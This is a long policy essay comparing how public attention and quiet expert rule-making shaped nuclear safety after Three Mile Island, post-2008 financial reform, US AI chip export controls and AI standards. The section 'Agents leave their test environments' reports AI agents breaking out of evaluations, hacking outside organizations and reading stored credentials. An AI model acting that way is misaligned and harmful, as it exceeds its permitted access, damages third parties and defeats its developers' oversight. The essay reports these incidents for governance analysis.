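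A separate study commissioned by the NRC, quoted in Devanney's blog post *TMI Lessons*, suggested that the accident's occurrence "in the glare of media spotlights, may be the best insurance" against another. Public attention faded, however, and a private inspection body that few voters have heard of did much of the later work to prevent a repeat.

### How the industry inspected itself

In December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission told the industry to police its own standards, electric companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had already set up a center to study the Three Mile Island accident and coordinate the technical response, according to the National Academies.

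INPO sends about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. Some are permanent staff, and others are on loan from the industry, including employees of competing plants. They spend two weeks watching how people work, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

INPO keeps its grades secret but shares them with the chief executives of all the companies. Once a year, its president gathers the executives, 26 of them in 2010, in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain the result on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO names only the plants that received a 1. A former senior manager compared that grade to winning an Academy Award.

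Plant owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage at their plants and charges less for plants with better INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would risk losing this coverage. Devanney adds that federal law makes owners share the cost of compensating the public after a serious accident at any plant.

INPO also had the backing of a government agency, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. But the shutdown came more than two years after INPO's first reports, and employees had apparently been neglecting dangerous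 equipment in the meantime.

This was informal rule-making with little public attention, which Culpepper would expect to suit the companies. It did, but their interests had changed because, after Three Mile Island, every nuclear company knew that an accident at another company's plant could end its own business. Dutch companies could ignore the Peters Committee because one company's poor governance did little harm to the others.

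### Safer plants, but few new ones

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil spill commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. These figures are encouraging, but they can't separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC's new rules, because both were introduced at the same time. Owners also had a financial reason to improve, since a plant earns more when it runs more of the time.

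Critics saw less progress. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of letting significant safety problems go unfixed for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could be impartial when the industry funded it.

Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, with utilities placing their last ones in 1978. Construction costs had been rising for years, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident made a recovery harder. In one later survey, opponents of building more plants outnumbered supporters for the first time, although most people did not want to close the existing ones. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until 1980, then granted more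 than 40 over the next nine years, mostly to plants begun in the 1970s. Companies canceled many others as safety changes, delays and high interest rates made unfinished plants more expensive. No American reactor begun after the accident was finished until 2023.

Whether that was a success depends on what people wanted. The accident made existing plants safer without closing them, but it also helped keep the country from building new ones that could have replaced coal, which has killed far more people than nuclear power. A supporter of an AI pause might welcome a similar halt to new development, but the accident alone did not cause the halt in nuclear construction.

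### What regulators missed before 2008

Much of the 2008 financial crisis began outside the commercial banks that supervisors watched most closely. Since 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission had supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary program that mostly let them assess their own risks. One of them, Bear Stearns, nearly failed in March 2008 after badly underestimating its exposure to falling house prices. Another, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt in September. That month the agency's chairman called the program "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

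Congress had also decided in 2000 to leave most privately negotiated derivatives unregulated. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had used them to guarantee huge amounts of mortgage debt without setting aside enough money to cover those guarantees. Each participant knew its own contracts, but no regulator could see how one company's failure would affect the rest.

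### Leaders set deadlines and experts wrote the rules

Before the crisis, finance ministers and central bankers did most of the G20's work. In November 2008 the G20's presidents and prime ministers met for the first time. In April 2009 they turned an existing group of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. In September they told the Basel Committee to agree on stronger capital rules by the end of 2010.

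The Committee met the deadline, completing Basel III about 15 months after that instruction. Basel II had taken almost six years. Basel III raised the highest-quality capital banks needed from 2% of their risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer they could use in bad times. It also limited banks' total borrowing and required them to hold enough cash or assets they could sell quickly to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

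Public anger gave leaders a reason to act and set a deadline for officials who might otherwise have argued for years. Specialists then worked out details that the public could not have supplied. This division of labor is useful to supporters of both expert-led AI rules and mass mobilization.

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, almost two years after Lehman's failure. The act set up a council to look for risks across the financial system, required tests of how large banks would cope with a severe recession, and moved many derivatives into clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers. It also created an agency to protect consumers from harmful financial products. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007, before most people knew there was a crisis, so the proposal was already available when reform became politically possible.

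The opportunity for financial reform had nearly passed before the Senate's Goldman Sachs hearings in 2010. Culpepper told Grossmann that the public had lost some of its focused anger after the initial crisis, and that the hearings revived it. A reform movement may therefore need a second revelation to complete its work, and it can't count on getting one.

### How long the financial rules lasted

The new rules were stricter, but many were also better. Higher capital requirements mostly strengthened an existing protection. The rule on withdrawals and the requirement to clear derivatives dealt with dangers that earlier rules largely did not cover. The new rules still focused mainly on the last crisis, when bad loans had caused most of the losses.

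Dodd-Frank automatically subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to tougher supervision. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Supporters said the original threshold burdened banks that could not threaten the whole system. Regional banks had lobbied for years to raise it, and few voters were still thinking about bank regulation. The Senate approved the change 67 to 31, with votes from both parties.

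Silicon Valley Bank was one of the banks that benefited. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed securities, which were very unlikely to default but lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and the bank failed. Two other large banks failed within two months.

The rollback probably contributed, but it was not the only cause. The Federal Reserve estimated in its review that, under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. But supervisors had already found serious problems at the bank and acted too slowly. The stress tests had also focused on recessions rather than rising interest rates, so a bank could have passed them and still had the same weakness.

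The 2023 bank failures had much less political effect. Regulators protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank within days, which calmed the public and removed much of the pressure for reform. The tougher capital rules they proposed that July never took effect. The main structure created after 2008 was still in place, however, as Downs would have expected. Culpepper told Grossmann that companies gradually wear down the rules that follow a scandal.

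### Mythos alarms officials

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused the first major AI shock of 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In April, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, including some banks, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

The early response came mainly from financial officials. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them. Yet the Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some banks could therefore study the danger directly while their supervisors could not. The NRC, by contrast, chose to depend on companies' records and had the power to demand more.

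Canada's banking regulator also emailed a warning to banks' technology chiefs in April. The public learned of it in July through an access-to-information request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The shock raised the issue's salience among elites first. Officials moved quickly, but only to issue warnings, and most voters had no way to judge whether those warnings were enough.

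In June, Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorized test. Warner wanted faster testing of models before release. The National Security Agency had not confirmed his secondhand account (IBTimes UK, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*). The same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off two newer models because users might be able to bypass their safeguards (Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). By July 1, the company was restoring access to one of them (Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*).

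### Agents leave their test environments

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Later details made the case look worse. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) took these figures from OpenAI's technical report. As at Three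 Mile Island, people inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the accident.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organizations. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). That is roughly one incident per 47,000 runs, but even a low rate leads to real break-ins when a company runs this many tests. Meta later reported a case of its own.

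Anthropic had run these tests without the monitoring and filters it normally uses to prevent misuse, although the models had received their usual safety training. Testers may remove such protections to learn what a model can do without them, so a model may be most dangerous before its release, when rules for products on the market don't yet apply.

The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. If so, publicity had a quick and useful effect without any new law, and Anthropic might not have found its incidents for some time if OpenAI had kept quiet.

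### Europe had a law ready

On August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had passed the Act two years earlier, so Europe did not have to write a law while attention lasted. It had the advantage Kingdon attributes to a finished draft, though nobody had planned the timing.

In October the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), officials had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. This is a small sign that the incidents had reduced deference to developers.

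*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of December 6, the European Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Kemeny Commission finished its report in seven months, but it only had to make recommendations, while European officials have to build a case that can survive a challenge in court.

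That case may be difficult. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Legal experts quoted in October doubted that the Act covered them, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If courts reject this argument, Europe's strict law will not cover some of the most worrying behavior that has occurred. Legislators would then have to amend it after public attention had probably moved on. In September, after the July disclosures, legislators in Washington and London proposed bans on superintelligence, but neither bill had the government's support.

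### Could AI developers create their own INPO?

Frontier developers have some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are only a few developers, and a serious accident at one could bring restrictions on all. They also know more than most government inspectors about how their systems fail.

However, electric companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share a better safety procedure without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The oil spill commission saw the same obstacle in offshore drilling, where companies also worried that cooperation might violate antitrust law. AI developers also have neither a shared insurer like the one that rewards good INPO grades nor a regulator like the NRC, which licenses every plant before it operates.

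It would also matter who runs such a body. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the American Petroleum Institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what nearly every company could already meet. An AI inspection body would face the same pressure to set weak standards if developers gave the job to a group that also lobbied for them. INPO's founders kept its inspections separate from lobbying while the Three Mile Island accident was still fresh in executives' minds.

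## US chip export controls since 2022

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US license to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials wrote the rule under an existing law, without a vote in Congress or a public campaign, and it disrupted trade worth billions of dollars. It is the largest real-world test of quiet AI governance so far, though it covers the chips used to train frontier models, and no government licenses the models themselves the way the NRC licenses reactors.

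### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress had passed as part of its annual defense bill. The act lets the Bureau issue export rules without first publishing a draft, so the Bureau released the finished rule and then asked for comments. The rule's limits on chip-making tools took effect the day of its release. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's note *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) predicted "total chaos for a while."

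Exporters now needed a license to send China any chip above certain performance limits, and the Bureau would deny most applications by default. Exporters also needed a license for some chip-making equipment, and for any American item going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. Americans could not help such a factory without a license, even if all its equipment was foreign. The restrictions on equipment and factories were meant to keep China from making the restricted chips itself.

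Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed them. The Bureau therefore used a foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad is subject to American export law if its makers used specified American software or technology, or if major equipment in the factory was itself made with them. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, which also make essential chipmaking tools, adopted their own export limits in 2023.

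The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued in the rule that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The bureau did not cite accidents or the loss of control over AI among its reasons.

### Scoring a chip

The rule gave each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

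Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can do more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. In the official example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, scores 4,800 either way, which was the limit.

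The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for one another.

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The rule restricted it because it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but was legal because it exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

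A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the first rule could be almost as useful for training. It dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, because companies could otherwise have bought many small chips instead of a few large ones. Half of an Nvidia A800, for example, would have scored only 2,496, but its density would still have been about 6. The new rule would have covered it, because it restricted chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600.

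Exporters of weaker data center chips had to notify the government, which could then require a license. This tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its score is just below the first limit of 2,400, and its density is just below the second limit of 3.2.

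| Chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The score also leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model. The H20 was poor for training, but it was good for answering users because it reads its memory faster than Nvidia's H100, a far more powerful chip that the rule restricted. The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness.

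When a rule sets an exact limit, companies can design products to fall just under it, as Nvidia twice did with its chips. Experts can close such gaps quickly if they have the authority, but the Bureau of Industry and Security still took a year to restrict one of those chips, the A800.

### From stricter rules to bargaining

The 2023 revision also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. It required licenses for exports to many more countries, because Chinese buyers had used third countries to get chips. In April 2024 the Bureau corrected errors in the revision, and in December it restricted 24 more types of chip-making tool and the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organizations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist.

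In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau issued its most ambitious version of the controls, the AI diffusion rule. It exempted 18 close allies from most limits and capped how much computing power most other countries could import. It also controlled some of the most capable AI models. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration reversed these restrictions in May, before companies had to comply.

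In April 2025, the White House put planned limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on hold after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. Within days, the government blocked the sales. It allowed them again in July after a White House meeting with Huang, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*.

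In August, the government agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell such chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. Many lawyers doubted that the deal was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids license fees. The deal was also hard to reconcile with the original argument that the chips endangered national security, since a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger they posed.

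In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 15,824, more than three times the limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. The Bureau changed its rules in January to review such sales case by case. Members of both parties objected, and experts told a House committee that keeping privately purchased chips from helping China's military would be nearly impossible, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

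At first the permission led to no sales. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official's testimony to that effect in late February. Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so by then both governments were limiting the trade.

### What the controls have achieved

Huang told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress, according to Fortune. He had an obvious commercial reason to think so, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what China would have built without the restrictions.

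The controls probably limited China's computing power. In a 2025 dataset covering perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing, the research institute Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. American companies were also spending more, so the controls do not explain the whole gap. But a senior Commerce official estimated in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The limits on chip-making tools are a likely reason for Huawei's low output. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

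A simple model shows how a shortage of chips could turn into months of delay. Suppose the computing power needed for a frontier model grows by a factor of g each year, and one country has 1/k as much as its rival. If it can match its rival only by having as much computing power, it reaches each level later by

12 × log(k) / log(g) months

If a country has a fifth as much computing power as its rival and computing power grows fourfold each year, the delay is about 14 months. If smuggling and overseas rentals doubled the country's supply, the delay would fall to about eight months.

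Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is less than the 14 months in the model, possibly because Chinese developers use chips more efficiently and learn from published research. Chinese models would probably have trailed somewhat even without controls, so the controls may have caused only a few months of this gap, although their effect could grow as China's older chips wear out.

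Loopholes shortened that delay. DeepSeek reported training the model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had modified in the same way as the A800 to comply with the 2022 rule. Chinese companies could legally buy them until late 2023. They could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors find only a small part of this trade. The National (2025) describes an indictment for exporting about 400 A100s over two years, or 0.3% of the middle estimate for 2024 alone.

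Nvidia long denied that smugglers were moving its most advanced chips to China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, first publicly admitted the smuggling on December 3, 2026, in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia therefore had private information about a possible leak, and it also had a strong financial reason not to investigate closely.

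### Whether the rule needed low salience

Few people outside the industry followed the 2022 rule. The Bureau received 43 relevant public comments, and one commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the scoring method.

The Bureau argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. Publishing a draft would have given them the same warning even if hardly any voters read it, because Chinese companies would have read it closely. The controls therefore benefited more clearly from secrecy before publication than from voters' lack of attention.

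Officials might well have issued the same rule if voters had been paying attention. Congress had already delegated the authority, and limiting China's access to military technology had support in both parties. The issue was also prominent among officials. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that senior officials hailed the rule as a paradigm shift. Low public attention probably spared officials a public argument about jobs and lost sales, but high elite attention and an existing law did more to make the rule possible.

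The rule is also a problem for Culpepper's theory, because Nvidia, a large company, lost while few voters were watching. One explanation is that it faced strong opponents inside the government. Defense and intelligence officials had their own expertise and did not have to accept Nvidia's account of what was safe to sell. Most AI safety rules lack a comparable group of officials to defend them.

### Bargaining and scandal

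Nvidia's lobbying at first succeeded without much public attention. Huang had access to the president, who could loosen the controls as easily as the previous administration had tightened them. The delegated authority that had let experts act without Congress also let the president overrule them. This later period fits Culpepper's theory better than 2022 does.

In 2025, Nvidia lobbied Congress, with White House support, to remove proposed chip limits from the annual defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the proposal, later told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

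The bargaining made the issue more prominent by giving opponents something simple to criticize. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang should testify under oath instead of "pushing his agenda in secret meetings." In June 2026 he declined her invitation to testify and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls again when he met China's president in September (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). But the dispute was still mostly among politicians and specialists.

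A scandal brought the debate over chip export controls to a much larger audience. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang left his job in November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He returned 11 days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said Trump called him twice while he was out and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren trying to return the discussion to policy: "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with."

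The government responded quickly to the scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes an interim rule of November 16 as the first policy response. *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026) reports that the government wanted to limit both smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

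Congress already had proposals ready, in line with Kingdon's account of policy windows. In July, Banks had secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration against the bill's chip provisions in September (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). On December 3, the day Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled his support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

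Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would limit remote use of advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
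- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chip-making tools, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Trump wants more military spending, which gives him a strong incentive to sign a defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures to restrict chip sales would pass. He expected lawmakers to bargain with Trump for them.

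The scandal seems to have helped the bills, though they had considerable support before it. There was no mass movement, and few voters demanded any particular threshold, but senators of both parties found it harder to defend Nvidia publicly. At the hearing, Banks remarked that Huang now claimed to favor limits he had once lobbied against. The Goldman Sachs hearings had a similar effect on financial reform.

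If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes, the 30-day review would also make the system less quiet. Officials could still write the technical rules, but the president could not loosen them as easily without a public fight. Expert rules may therefore need some public attention to last when someone tries to reverse them.

### Quiet at home, loud in Beijing

Most Americans had no reason to read a technical regulation about chip scores, but China did, because the rule threatened its whole AI industry. Leicht and others worry that public campaigns about the stakes of AGI will persuade rival governments to race. The chip controls could have signaled the same stakes without any campaign.

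The export controls may have been a more convincing signal than protests that AI is decisive, because the United States gave up billions of dollars in sales to impose them, while a protester can make the same claim without giving anything up. The Bureau of Industry and Security also published its reasons, warning in its 2023 revision that frontier models had "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications," including cyberattacks and automated weapons.

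China was already aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal it had announced in 2017 and that the 2022 rule cited. It had also been subsidizing its chip industry for years. The controls probably convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on American suppliers. In 2024, China set up a new state chip fund of about $47 billion, larger than its two predecessors, but it might have increased its support even without the controls.

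China's reactions since then suggest growing distrust. In July 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). A year later, Chow (2026) reported China's objections to the measures in the defense bill in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

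Quiet governance can therefore still signal to a rival that AI is worth competing for if its rules target that rival. A testing standard that applied equally to American developers would probably have sent a weaker signal.

### Whether chip controls are AI safety

The controls restrict China but not the American companies that train the most capable models. Supporters who worry about catastrophic risk therefore have to argue that the controls improve safety indirectly.

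One argument for the export controls is that they give American developers more time. Suppose the controls increase those developers' lead from six months to nine. Each could spend three more months testing a dangerous model and still be as far ahead as it would have been without the controls. A larger lead would also make a temporary American pause less risky. But the controls don't require developers to use the time this way, and competition among American companies discourages it. Jensen Huang's case for exports also assumes a race. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that America must win the AI competition and that the world's AI should run on American technology.

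The controls may also build tools that a treaty would need. Officials now have a common way to score chips, experience with licensing them and perhaps soon a way to track them. MIRI's draft pause treaty depends on knowing where advanced chips are.

However, the same tools may be harder to use with China because of how the United States introduced them. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain tracking devices, and they are unlikely to welcome such a device as a neutral means of verification. If China makes enough of its own chips, Washington will also have much less influence through export law over how China uses them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a commercial version of this argument, which supporters of a treaty should take seriously even though Nvidia profits from it.

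The controls are best described as security policy that may help AI safety. They slow only one group of developers. To make AI safer through them, the United States would have to use the extra time to regulate its own companies or negotiate with China, and it has so far done little of either.

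## How far standards, voluntary testing and government purchasing reach AI developers

Chip controls don't restrict American frontier developers, so officials who want to influence those companies without a new law mostly use standards, voluntary testing and government purchasing. How strongly each one influences a developer depends on what the developer has to do, who checks, and what the developer loses by refusing.

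### Standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It recommends that a company put someone in charge of AI risks, work out where a system could cause harm, test for those harms and decide what to do about them. A 2024 supplement on generative AI added risks such as help with making weapons. The framework sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and NIST does not inspect or certify the companies that use it. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the framework is not binding, so a developer can ignore it without direct penalty.

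ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which it handles AI. A company that wants a certificate pays a private auditor to check this system and return each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

The auditor checks how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. Wasi and colleagues point out the same limit in ISO 27001, an older standard for information security. A model can respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried before certification. A developer could therefore follow all its procedures, keep its certificate and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Wasi and colleagues want each AI system to carry a machine-readable label, but their core measures are bias, energy use and the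 origin of training data, none of which would reveal a dangerous capability.

European standards carry more legal weight. If a company follows an official standard written to support the AI Act, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish these standards by April 2025, but the first draft did not reach public comment until that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

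A slow committee can therefore delay a law that legislators have already passed. That could suit companies that dislike the law, and many members of the European committee work for companies or consultancies. But the committee may also be slow because its members decide by consensus and experts have not settled how to test many of the things the law requires. These standards mainly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so they don't directly govern how a frontier developer trains its models.

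### How a voluntary standard gains force

The European presumption gives companies a reason to follow a standard. They may meet the legal requirement another way, but then they have to prove that their method works. American states have used similar incentives. A Texas law, for example, gives some protection to a company that finds its own violation while substantially following NIST's framework.

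Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, as an example of a standard that gained force through contracts. A US executive order and later purchasing rules made it a standard requirement for suppliers. Large private customers can do the same by buying only from companies with an ISO certificate. A developer that refuses to get certified then loses sales, but only those to customers that require the certificate.

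Insurers could also charge certified developers less, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants with good safety grades. This would work best for ordinary losses. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer that will pay only a small part of a loss has little reason to charge for the rest of the risk.

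Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A developer that ignored a well-known test might struggle to convince a jury that it took reasonable care. Following common practice is not a complete defense, because courts can demand more than a weak industry standard, though usually only after someone has suffered harm. In 1928, two American tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm that radio receivers would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two tugs liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

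### The EU's code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it explains one way to meet duties that the AI Act enforces with fines. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents.

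A developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests its models for at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, and normally has outside experts test it. The developer must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties are far more specific than NIST's. But the developer proposes its own limit on acceptable risk, so the code's strictness depends partly on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge that limit.

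By August 2025 the signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list.

Although Meta refused to sign, it must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. The Commission told companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information. Signing therefore adds less to a developer's duties than it appears to, because the Act could impose most of the same duties anyway.

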